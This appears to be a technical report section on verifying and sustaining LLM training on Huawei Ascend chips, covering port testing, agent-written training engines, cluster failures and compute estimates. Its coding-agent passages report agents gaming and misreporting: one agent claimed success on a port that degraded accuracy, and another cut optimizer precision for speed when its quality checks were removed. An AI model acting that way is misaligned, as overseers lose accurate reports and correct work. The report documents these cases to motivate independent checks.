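*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how long a silent fault can take to show. A fault in Megatron-LM made chips select some wrong entries when several of them shared the table that turns tokens into numbers. The loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3%. The team found the fault after one step, in 54 seconds, by comparing internal values instead. They also reproduced 11 known silent faults in NVIDIA's training software and found three new ones. A port to Ascend could inherit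 some such faults through MindSpeed.

Rounding can also cause a failure that builds up over thousands of steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a small GPT-2 model whose loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. They traced the failure to the attention output in the second layer, which the program computed in BF16. The backward pass uses that output to calculate a correction, δ, for each token, so the rounding errors reached the gradients:

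gradient error ≈ α × (sum over tokens of δ in BF16 − δ in FP32) × R

Here α is a constant and R is a pattern of weights that stayed nearly the same across tokens and steps. The errors in δ were mostly positive, so every step pushed the weights a little further in the same direction. Random errors would mostly have cancelled. Computing the attention output in 32 bits stopped the failure.

This happened on NVIDIA A100 chips with standard software. So if the loss explodes during training on Ascend, a laboratory cannot assume that the port caused it and needs a reference run to find out.

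### From single operators to a long run

Engineers start with the smallest tests because these take little compute and show where a fault is. They also need larger tests because some faults appear only when many parts work together. Liu and colleagues describe this process for TeleChat3-MoE, a series of models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

The first tests compared the output of single operators with that of a CPU program that did the same calculation more precisely. The CPU computed in 32 bits for 16-bit inputs and could use 64 bits for 32-bit inputs. The permitted error depended on how many numbers the operator added up.

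| Additions in the operator | Tolerance in FP32 | Tolerance in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.0008 | 0.1 |
| 200,000 | 0.008 | 0.2 |

The sparse-matrix kernel in *AscSpMM* would pass this test if the tolerances are relative errors. Its longest sums had about 1,600 non-zero terms, and its largest error was 0.0021. But the tolerances for long FP16 sums are so loose that a kernel could return a total that is 10% too low and still pass. Limiting the size of the error would also miss the failure that Qiu and Yao studied, in which the errors were small but had the same sign. A careful team would check the average error as well as the largest one.

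A correct operator can fail its test when the inputs are unusual. One operator in the TeleChat3 work multiplied a row of numbers together, and its backward pass divided by one of the inputs. When that input was tiny, the division magnified a harmless rounding error beyond the tolerance. The team set a lower limit on the test inputs to prevent such false alarms, so the test does not cover what happens if tiny values occur in training.

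The next test covers a whole layer. Jiang and colleagues give the same input to matching parts of the port and the reference, then compare the outputs and gradients:

relative error = ‖reference − port‖ ÷ ‖reference‖

To find out how much error is normal, they run the reference a second time with its input changed by about one rounding error. In their tests, correct programs differed from the reference by about as much as this second run did, while two real faults caused errors roughly 100 times the rounding error of BF16. They also give each part a fresh input, so that an error in one layer does not spread to the next and hide where it started.

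A complete training step adds the loss and the optimizer. Liu and colleagues began with one chip, a tiny model and no parallelism. They gave both programs the same initial weights, data and settings, and fixed the random choices. They looked for the fault in the forward pass if the first loss differed, and in the gradients and the optimizer if only the later losses differed.

This method found a fault before a training run on thousands of chips began. The loss on Ascend had diverged substantially from that on another platform. The first loss matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the results differed after the backward pass. The engineers saved intermediate values on both platforms and found that the frameworks differed in how they applied weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. Tests of single operators could not have found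 the problem, because the chip and its kernels were not at fault.

The engineers then added chips and turned on parallelism, which introduces new kinds of errors. A program may fail to sum the gradients under data parallelism, or to divide a loss by the number of chips under tensor parallelism. Splitting a text across chips can give tokens the wrong positions, and expert parallelism can combine the experts' results incorrectly. The team kept a separate cluster for comparing results before and after every change in the parallel layout.

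It can be hard to decide how much disagreement to accept at this stage. Wen and colleagues reject a step if its gradient error exceeds four times the measured noise. Among the steps they examined, correct ones had errors of up to 3.44 times the noise and faulty ones had errors of at least 4.35 times, so the margin was narrow.

A short training run tests whether small differences stay small. Ant Group, the Chinese company that developed the Ling 2.0 family of models, compared one model's loss on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and on other chips. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the difference kept fluctuating around zero, with a mean within one thousandth. *MindVL* (2025) reports a similar comparison on Ascend, where the loss curves of a new framework and Huawei's original one almost overlapped. Such a match is good evidence, but a short run would have missed the fault that took 4,000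 steps to appear.

*Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group trained an earlier model with about 300 billion parameters. The team verified the basic operations and communication on the new platform before starting large-scale training, but the loss still diverged from the reference. They found differences in tensor parallelism and in an extra loss term, errors in some communication operations, and wrong gradients in the part of the model that chooses experts. Each looked negligible in a small test, but together they changed the outcome of training.

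After the repairs, versions of the model trained on two kinds of accelerator scored almost the same on most benchmarks. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, they scored 82.3% and 82.5%. On the mathematics competition AIME, they scored 33% and 27%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. A long comparison like this is the best evidence that a port works, but also by far the most expensive, because the laboratory needs a second training run on hardware it already trusts.

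### What coding agents change

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and revise code. They are good at the repetitive parts of a port, such as replacing unsupported calls, reading error messages and trying many versions of a kernel. AuraKernel, the Shenzhen team's agent, did this for single kernels, and other agents now work on whole training programs.

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to speed up training programs that a migration tool had already moved to the Ascend 910C. One program trained a small language model in 128 seconds on eight NVIDIA H100s but took 563 seconds on eight Ascend chips. The H100's faster specifications explain only a factor of about 1.3. Much of the remaining gap came from PyTorch's compiler, which cut the H100 time from 338 seconds to 128 by merging many small operations. Ascend's compiler could not produce a working version of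 the whole program.

The agent therefore compared the NVIDIA program before and after compilation, worked out what the compiler had improved, and made similar changes by hand on Ascend. With 12 hours for tuning, it cut the time to 283 seconds, while an agent without this guidance reached 419 seconds. Over 27 versions of the program, the average training time on Ascend fell from 4.0 to 2.0 times that on NVIDIA chips.

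Each program had to reach a fixed loss on unseen text at the same step as the original. This is a reasonable test for a run of a few minutes, but it would not rule out a fault that takes thousands of steps to appear.

A study of ports to Google's TPUs gives a better idea of how much human labour remains. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code port ten small research projects. Eight met their goal, with an average of 2.4 human interventions and an agent cost of $2 to $23 per project. Of 70 attempts to run the programs, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message, though some of these were only very slow.

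One agent reported success on a port that had changed how the model trained. A library limited the size of the gradients on each of four chips before averaging them, when it should have averaged them first. Accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%, but the program finished normally. The researchers noticed because they had an independent result for comparison. Writing a port takes much less work with agents, but a team still has to supply a reference result and tests that the agent cannot influence.

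### ForgeTrain: a training engine from an empty repository

In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote entire training programs without starting from existing code. Megatron-LM and MindSpeed have to support many models and layouts, which adds overhead and rules out some optimisations. ForgeTrain produces a separate program, or engine, for each combination of model and chip.

A person supplies a working training script and a short configuration file. An agent runs the script once on the target chip and records the intermediate results, including activations, gradients, optimizer states and the order of communication. These records become the golden reference. On Ascend, the reference was MindSpeed for a 1-billion-parameter model and PyTorch with torch_npu for a 130-million-parameter model.

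In the first stage, every recorded number has to match exactly:

max |engine − reference| = 0

For the 130-million-parameter model, this check covered 365 arrays of numbers, 128 from the forward pass and 237 from the backward pass. An exact match rules out problems that a loss curve could miss, such as two errors that cancel out or an inaccurate kernel that happens to do well on easy data. Requiring an exact match also forces the engine to add numbers in the same order as the reference, which prevents many optimisations. The first exact version of the small engine had an MFU of 9.7%, and the agent could raise it only to 15.3% while keeping the match.

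The second stage allows rounding to differ, so the agent may reorder sums, merge kernels and overlap communication as long as training quality stays the same. After each change, a real training run measures both speed and quality. The loss must match the reference to within the normal variation between runs, and the team also checks gradient norms and downstream test results. If a change fails, the system restores the previous version. This stage raised the small engine's MFU to 24.9%, and the largest late gain came from merging the operations that calculate the loss.

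The agent cannot edit the tests, and a second agent checks its work for cheating. In experiments on H100 chips, an agent working without these rules reduced the optimizer's precision from 32 to 16 bits to gain speed. When the team kept the intermediate goals but removed the quality limits, another agent still treated exact agreement as a requirement, and its engine stayed near 37% MFU, compared with 46.1% for the full system.

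The Ascend engines were faster than the existing frameworks in every comparison:

| Model | Ascend devices | Existing framework's MFU | ForgeTrain's MFU | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, speed test | 2 | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| 130 million parameters, speed test | 2 | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, long training run | 32 | 33.6% | 37.0% | 10% |
| 130 million parameters, long training run | 2 | 23.0% | 24.9% | 8% |

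The team measured the headline gains of 15.5% and 33.2% on only two devices. In the long runs that tested correctness, the gains were 10% and 8%. For the smaller model, the engine that passed the long test was slower than the one that produced the 33.2% gain. An appendix leaves open whether MindSpeed's own log counts FLOPs the same way, which could affect the comparison for the larger model.

The evidence that the port trains correctly is good but incomplete. MindSpeed and the new engine each trained the 1-billion-parameter model for 48,000 steps from a checkpoint at step 480,000. Their final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226. These runs are long enough to expose many faults that build up slowly, but they cover only the last part of training, when the learning rate falls and the parameters change less.

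On downstream benchmarks, the model trained with the new engine scored higher on four and lower on four, with an average of 38.2% against 38.9% for the other model. He and colleagues conclude that the two engines are interchangeable, but two of the drops are fairly large: 4.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 4.7 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. BBH has more than 6,000 questions, so chance in which questions were chosen does not explain its gap, but ordinary variation between training runs might. A second run with MindSpeed would have shown how large that variation is.

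The 130-million-parameter engine completed the entire training process, including fine-tuning, and its model beat the reference on four of five benchmarks. The agent for this engine used GLM-5.2, a language model from China, so a Chinese laboratory could use the method without showing its code to an American AI company.

ForgeTrain saves the most labour on work that used to take specialists weeks. On H100 chips, one engine became faster than Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its final speed in another two to three days. Each engine suits only one model and chip, so a change of design requires a new engine, and nobody has tested how well such engines can be maintained over years.

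It is also unclear whether the method works at the scale that matters for an agreement. The Ascend tests used only small dense models and data parallelism, on at most 32 devices. A large MoE model also needs tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, and Ant Group found several of its faults in those. On H100 chips, the agents built an engine for a 16-billion-parameter MoE model, but the team did not test that engine in a long training run.

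### Porting without a reference on the chip

ForgeTrain's exact match was possible because a working program, MindSpeed, already existed on the same chip. The match doesn't prove that the calculations are correct, because if MindSpeed had calculated a gradient wrongly, an exact copy would repeat the error. Ascend now has several working frameworks for comparison, but a state with a new chip might have none.

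Its engineers could still test single operators against a CPU, as the TeleChat3 team did. They could check a backward kernel using the forward calculation, by changing an input *x* slightly and measuring the effect on the output:

gradient ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) ÷ 2h

This needs high precision, because rounding would otherwise hide the small difference. Communication is easier to test. Wen and colleagues check collective operations by having every chip send a known number, so they know in advance what the sum must be.

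Once the operators are verified, the team could use them to build a simple, slow training program on one chip and compare a whole training step with the same step on a CPU. That program would then be the reference for checking faster versions and every parallel layout, and agents could take over much of the work from that point. The team could also load an open model's weights and compute the loss on a text for which the correct loss is known. A wrong result would mean there is an error in the forward pass or the loading code.

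New model designs are harder to check. When Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no independent training implementation existed, so they could not judge whether its layers were correct. DeepSeek's inference code covered only the forward pass, and comparing different settings of the same framework would have missed any fault common to all of them.

CPUs are too slow to serve as a reference for long runs. A server that sustained 5 trillion operations per second could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens in about a week, but would take more than 6,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A modest number of NVIDIA chips would provide much of the missing reference by repeating short and medium runs of smaller models.

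He et al. cite VibeTensor, a deep-learning system that agents wrote without a reference, as a warning. It runs 1.7 to 6.2 times slower than PyTorch, and they attribute this to the lack of a standard that the whole system had to meet. One research prototype is weak evidence for that explanation. For a team with no trusted hardware, the greater danger is probably a fault whose effects build slowly during its first large run. The team might not notice it until the model had used weeks of cluster time and scored badly on benchmarks.

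## Keeping a long training run alive

Even a fast, correct port is of little use for training a large model if it cannot keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known model that a laboratory failed to train on domestic chips.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train R2

Nearly all public information about DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips comes from one Financial Times article of 14 August 2025, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), which Ars Technica republished. The article's sources on R2 were all anonymous, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei responded to a request for comment.

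| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to use Ascend instead of NVIDIA chips | Three people familiar with the matter |
| Persistent technical problems with R2 led DeepSeek to train on NVIDIA chips and keep Ascend for inference | The same people |
| These problems were the main reason the launch slipped from May | One person |
| Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on Ascend | Two people |
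| Labelling the data took longer than expected, which also delayed the launch | Another person |
| Chinese chips have stability problems, slower links and weaker software than NVIDIA's | "Industry insiders", speaking of Chinese chips in general |

Later accounts applied the general complaints in the last row to R2. Slashdot quotes a version from The Register in which DeepSeek spent months on failed attempts because of unstable chips, slow links and immature software. Olcott and Wu did not say how long the attempt lasted or attribute its failure to these weaknesses. The Register also reported that DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's H20, but the original article did not specify which NVIDIA chip. SiliconANGLE (2025) credited the anonymous sources to Reuters and the remark about weak software to Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley. In the republished article, Gupta speaks only of "growing pains"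 in training and expects Huawei to overcome them. All these accounts rely on the same few people, so they do not confirm one another.

Olcott and Wu do not say which Ascend chip DeepSeek used, how many it had or how the runs failed. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was pretraining a new model or post-training an existing one, as it did to make R1 from V3.

### Unstable chips, slow links or weak software

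Unstable chips alone could have ended the run, but four months before the article, Huawei had reported completing a long run. *Pangu Ultra* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes how the team pretrained a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. At least some Ascend chips were therefore stable enough for a long run when Huawei's own staff maintained them.

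Slow links usually make a run slower without stopping it. According to Blablová and Rahman, NVIDIA's NVLink is more than ten times as fast as the PCIe 4.0 standard used with the Ascend 910C, though Huawei has since developed a faster link, the Unified Bus. How much time a slow link adds depends on the model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the MoE model V4-Pro can exchange tokens while it computes, without losing time, if it has one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing power. Huawei's cluster for Pangu Ultra had links of 25 gigabytes per second between servers, enough for about 154 TFLOP/s, or roughly half the peak of a 910B. An MoE model like V4-Pro would therefore have lost time on that cluster whenever tokens moved between servers.

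Weak software is probably the best explanation for why Huawei succeeded and DeepSeek did not. Huawei's team could change the libraries and firmware, and it trained a dense model, which doesn't need to exchange tokens between experts. DeepSeek's own training code was written for NVIDIA chips, and V3 was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. But this explanation is inferred from two very different projects, and DeepSeek had Huawei engineers there to help with such problems.

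Outsiders cannot tell how much each of the three weaknesses contributed, because all of them can produce the same symptom. A collective operation may never finish because of a dead chip, a bad cable or a fault in HCCL. Engineers would look for patterns in where the failures occur. Repeated failures on one server suggest faulty hardware, while repeated failures at the same training step suggest faulty software, provided the program calculates exactly the same numbers each time. DeepSeek built kernels with this property for V4, partly to make hardware and software faults easier to find. No record of where R2's failures occurred is public. "No successful run" could even mean that the program kept running but trained badly or far too slowly.

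R2 was one failed attempt by a very strong team, and the cause is unknown. It is a reason to doubt that a new team would succeed quickly on the same chips, but one case is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### Why large clusters fail more often

Because one failed chip can stop a whole pretraining run, interruptions become more frequent as the cluster grows. If chips fail independently and at the same rate, then:

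time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ N

where N is the number of chips. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models gives a useful reference point. In 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100s, the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. This works out at one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would fail about every two days, and one of 50,000 about every hour.

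A test on a few dozen chips is therefore a weak check of reliability. At Meta's failure rate, failures on 64 chips would be about a month apart on average. The 800-step stability test in *SLAI T-Rex*, which used 64 packages, could easily have finished without a hardware failure even if the chips were several times less reliable than Meta's.

The formula is only a rough guide because a faulty switch can disconnect many chips at once, and some software faults stop a run equally often regardless of how many chips it uses. Meta's count also includes network and software failures, so it does not measure chip quality alone.

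### How often to save

To avoid starting again after each failure, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, the optimizer's records and the position in the training data. Saving too often wastes time on the saves, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let S be the time a save takes, T the time between saves, F the time between failures and R the time needed to restart. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is approximately:

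lost share = S/T + T/2F + R/F

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the standard checkpoint rule:

T = √(2 × S × F)

Goodput, the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that is kept, is then about 1 − √(2S/F) − R/F.

Suppose a save takes 2 minutes and a restart takes 10. With a failure every 3 hours, the program should save every 27 minutes. Saving and repeated work each take 7.5% of the time and restarts take 5.6%, which leaves a goodput of about 80%. With a failure every 12 hours, the best interval is 54 minutes and goodput rises to about 91%.

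| Time between failures | Cluster size at Meta's failure rate | Time between saves | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 51,000 chips | 15 minutes | Roughly 60% |
| 3 hours | 17,000 chips | 27 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 4,200 chips | 54 minutes | 91% |
| 2 days | 1,100 chips | 107 minutes | 96% |

Failures therefore matter much less for small clusters. The 1,000-package cluster in the first section would need 52 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP without interruptions. At Meta's failure rate, it would need 54 days. If its chips failed ten times as often, it would need only about 61 days.

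Software can improve goodput without making the hardware more reliable. The optimizer's records for DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up about 19 terabytes, so saving them in 2 minutes requires storage that writes 160 gigabytes per second. A better program copies the records to the host processors' memory, then writes them to storage in the background while training continues. If this cut the pause to 10 seconds, goodput with a failure every 3 hours would rise from 80% to 90%. That gain is nearly as large as the gain from making the cluster four times as reliable. Meta kept its goodput above 90% despite a failure about every 3 hours, so it must have lost less time to saves and restarts than the cluster in the example.

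Immature software can do the most damage during restarts. The 10-minute restart has to include noticing the failure, finding and replacing the broken part, and loading the checkpoint. A team that does this by hand might need 2 hours. With a failure every 12 hours, that would cut its goodput from 91% to 76%.

### Losing progress without a crash

A run can also lose progress while all its chips are working, because the training loss sometimes jumps suddenly and engineers have to return to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek had this problem with V4, which it probably trained on NVIDIA chips. Going back to a checkpoint helped for a while, but the jumps recurred. The team traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers, and the mechanism for choosing experts seemed to make those values worse.

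DeepSeek found two remedies for sudden jumps in the loss. One was to limit the values inside the activation function. The other, called anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for each batch using a slightly older version of the weights. This makes training about 20% slower, so the program uses it only after the loss jumps. The program goes back a short way, trains with anticipatory routing for a while and then returns to normal training. According to DeepSeek, the overall slowdown was negligible.

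Huawei's Pangu team avoided jumps in the loss by changing the model. A deep network can become unstable when the outputs of its layers vary too much in size, so the team normalised each part's output as well as its input, and made the initial weights smaller. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, the usual design had clear jumps in the loss and the new one had almost none, and the full Pangu Ultra run had none.

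### What laboratories have trained on domestic chips

Announcements often blur pretraining, post-training and inference. Only pretraining starts from random weights, and it usually occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Post-training and inference can also continue through some failures that would stop a pretraining run. In reinforcement learning, for example, separate servers generate the model's answers. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes software that regularly checks these servers and can keep working if one fails. Success in post-training or inference is therefore weak evidence that a cluster could sustain a long pretraining run.

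| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Ascend | Ascend | Not stated |
| LongCat-2.0 | Domestic chips, almost certainly Ascend | Domestic chips, almost certainly Ascend | Domestic chips |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Almost certainly NVIDIA | Not disclosed; a Shenzhen team later trained V4-Pro further on Ascend | NVIDIA and Ascend |
| GLM-5 | Not disclosed, probably NVIDIA | At least partly NVIDIA | Seven Chinese chip platforms, among others |

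Huawei and China Telecom also pretrained Pangu Ultra MoE and Xing 4 on Ascend.

DeepSeek has not said which chips it used to train its V4 model. According to its technical report, the team tested a method for exchanging tokens between experts on two platforms, one of which was Ascend, but the speedups it gives are for inference. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that Huawei had several weeks before the release to prepare its software for the model, and that an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on NVIDIA's most advanced chips.

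The published weights provide better evidence. A model's weights begin as random numbers that depend partly on how the program divides the work among a chip's processor cores, and traces of these numbers remain after training. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced these traces. V4-Flash matched an NVIDIA chip with 148 cores, the B200 or B300. V4-Pro matched one with 152, the GB200 or GB300.

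The matches were far too strong to be chance, and the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It identifies only the chip used to create the initial weights. A laboratory could create them on one chip and train on another, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek did so.

Pangu Ultra, Huawei's dense model, is the clearest documented case of pretraining on domestic chips. It took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, more than ten times the limit in the draft agreement. The team reports an MFU of over 52%, compared with 30.0% for Pangu Ultra MoE. Dense models are easier to run efficiently, though the team does not state the peak throughput it used to calculate MFU.

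The technical report gives no dates for the run and no count of crashes or restarts. If the chips were 910Bs, as their memory and the server layout suggest, the training would have taken 76 to 97 days without interruptions, depending on the chips' exact peak speed. Dividing that time by the actual duration would give the goodput. The loss curve has no jumps, but this shows only that the training was numerically stable, since a run that crashes every hour can still have a smooth loss curve if it restarts correctly.

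The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an MoE model, on 30 June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average. Meituan says it pretrained the model from scratch on more than 30 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 50,000 domestic cards (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported that it was China's largest model trained on domestic chips.

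Meituan described the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", but its account of the training mentions Huawei's HCCL, so the chips were almost certainly Ascend. Unemployment Labs found no trace of NVIDIA chips in the weights, which supports Meituan's account, though less strongly than a match to Ascend chips would.

Meituan disclosed more about interruptions than Huawei did. Its engineers improved how the program handles HCCL errors, automated recovery, and let the run change how many cards it uses so that it doesn't have to wait for a broken card to be replaced. These changes cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70%. The team also used operators that always return identical results for the same input and compared results bit by bit, which can expose a chip that miscalculates without crashing.

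Cutting the failure rate by 70% makes the time between failures about 3.3 times as long, but the benefit depends heavily on the starting rate, and Meituan did not publish the rate before or after. With the 2-minute saves and 10-minute restarts of the earlier example, goodput would have risen from roughly 60% to 81% if the cluster had originally failed every hour, but only from 91% to 96% if it had failed every 12 hours.

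The cluster processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day in steady operation. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens take about a month. If all 50,000 cards worked on the run, each delivered about 67 TFLOP/s by the six-FLOP rule, not far above the 56 TFLOP/s per chip for Pangu Ultra MoE. The daily figure probably excludes long interruptions, and Meituan did not say how long the whole run took. Even so, LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence that Ascend software can now support very large-scale pretraining.

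Zhipu says it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip*. Writers have made the same claim about GLM-5, a language model with 744 billion parameters. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* states it as fact and specifies the Ascend 910B. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, attributes the claim to Reuters but adds that Zhipu has not confirmed it.

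Zhipu's technical report gives little support for the claim. It does not identify the chips Zhipu used for pretraining. Its chapter on Chinese chips covers seven platforms but is about inference. It describes compressing the model to fit on one Ascend server, fusing kernels and adapting inference engines.

The account of reinforcement learning also points to NVIDIA hardware. The team compared several versions of an operator that selects the most relevant tokens. The CUDA version could select different tokens for the same input, which severely damaged the model within a few training steps. The team switched to PyTorch's standard version, which was slower but always made the same selection. Testing the CUDA version required NVIDIA chips, so Zhipu must have used some during post-training. Unemployment Labs also found that the newest Zhipu model it could read matched NVIDIA's Hopper generation.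 The claim that GLM-5 needed no NVIDIA hardware is therefore almost certainly wrong.

**DeepSeek V5.** DeepSeek may try again to train a model on Ascend chips, which it could not complete with R2. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) relays a STAR Market Daily report based on several unnamed industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. If DeepSeek publishes the number of chips, the tokens processed per day and the dates of the run, outsiders will be able to estimate its goodput, which they cannot do for Pangu Ultra or LongCat-2.0.

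## Calculating the usable output of a chip stock

An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a state has can estimate their usable output with a single multiplication:

usable output = chips × peak rate × MFU × goodput × training time left after the port

The first two factors give the rated speed of the stock. MFU accounts for losses while the program is running, and goodput accounts for crashes, restarts and repeated work. The last factor excludes the months when engineers are still getting the software to train properly.

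Suppose a state has 100,000 Ascend 910C packages and 100 days left after the port. Tan's figure of 300 PFLOP/s for 384 chips works out to a peak of 0.78 PFLOP/s per package, or 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the whole stock. At that rate, the stock would perform 6.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 6.1 × 10²⁶ with a goodput of 90%.

The MFU makes the largest difference. *SLAI T-Rex* reports an MFU of 11.67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro before software tuning and 34.22% after. The stock delivers 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lower MFU and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the higher one. Even the lower output is 71 times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft agreement.

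Both estimates assume that an MFU from about 1,000 chips would hold for 100,000. An analyst can test this assumption with the throughput of other runs, without needing to know the peak rate. Sun and colleagues measured 67.4 TFLOP/s per die, or 135 per package, when training a 505-billion-parameter MoE model on 384 packages. The throughput for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, trained on a cluster of 50,000 cards, works out to about 67 TFLOP/s per card.

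| Basis for the estimate | TFLOP/s per package | Output of 100,000 packages in 100 days at 90% goodput |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tuned software | 267 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 505-billion-parameter MoE model | 135 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, original recipe | 91 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| LongCat-2.0 | 67 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last row assumes that Meituan's cards were 910C packages, which the company has not confirmed, and that the run used all of them. Still, the largest known run on domestic chips supports an estimate near the bottom of the range. A state could get closer to the top by splitting its chips among many smaller runs, but then no single model would get all the computation.

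### Testing the formula on a known run

For most training runs, outsiders know too few of the factors to check the formula. An exception is Beam, an MoE model that the American company Reflection AI trained on NVIDIA chips. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 GB300 chips. The pretraining took 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule.

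The report also gives every factor in the formula: a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip, an average MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77.0%. Together they predict 3.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 8% too high. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, and leaving those days out would make the prediction almost exactly right. But Reflection says its goodput already accounts for them, so the match may be a coincidence. Either way, an 8% error is small compared with the uncertainty about a hidden stock.

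The right MFU for this formula is the average, because only the average includes the slowdown after restarts. Beam's MFU in steady operation was 21%, and using that figure would overestimate the output by 27%. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and after a restart the cluster typically needed 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Goodput does not count this time as lost, because the chips were already making progress that the run kept.

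Most published MFUs for Ascend are more like Beam's 21% than its 18%, because laboratories usually measure them during an undisturbed stretch of training. Sun and colleagues based the figures for their MoE model on 21 steps, which took less than three minutes. An analyst who combines such an MFU with a goodput estimate should lower the result, which would be a correction of about 14% for Beam and more for a cluster that crashes more often.

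### Why published MFUs are hard to compare

MoE models usually have a much lower MFU than dense ones, even on mature hardware. Using Megatron-LM on H100 chips, He et al. measured 48.5% for a 1-billion-parameter dense model but only 23.5% for a 16-billion-parameter MoE model. Sun et al. found a similar difference on Ascend, with 48.0% for a dense model and 19.1% for the large MoE model. Comparing a dense model on NVIDIA chips with an MoE model on Ascend would therefore make the domestic software look less than half as good as it is.

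Beam is a better comparison for Sun and colleagues' MoE model. The two are almost the same size, and the Ascend model's throughput implies that it has roughly 20 billion active parameters. Beam's steady MFU of 21% is only slightly higher than the Ascend model's 19.1%, so an MFU of about 20% is not a sign of bad software. However, Reflection achieved its MFU on 16 times as many chips, which is harder. Similar MFU also does not mean similar output, since each of Reflection's chips delivered about 473 TFLOP/s at 21%, 3.5 times as much as an Ascend package.

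Laboratories also count FLOPs differently, especially for attention. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so it needs just half of all possible token pairs. Sun et al. and He et al. count only that half, Ding et al. use a formula that counts all pairs, and Reflection leaves attention out.

The way attention is counted can change the MFU considerably. In He and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, attention accounts for 26.5% of the FLOPs. The team reports an MFU of 30.6% for its fastest engine on Ascend. The same engine would have an MFU of 22.5% by Reflection's rule and 38.7% by Ding and colleagues' rule. The effect grows with text length. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, partly because Reflection's count excludes attention, which was the fastest-growing part of the work.

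The variants of the 910B also differ in peak rate. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on computing with encrypted data, gives the 910B3 a peak of 295 TFLOP/s. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 TFLOP/s for a "910B" with 24 cores. An analyst who knows only that a state has 910Bs could be wrong about their peak rate by 27%, even before accounting for software.

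| Chip | AI cores | Peak in 16-bit arithmetic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 20 | 295 TFLOP/s | Xue and colleagues; *AscendFHE* for the 910B3 |
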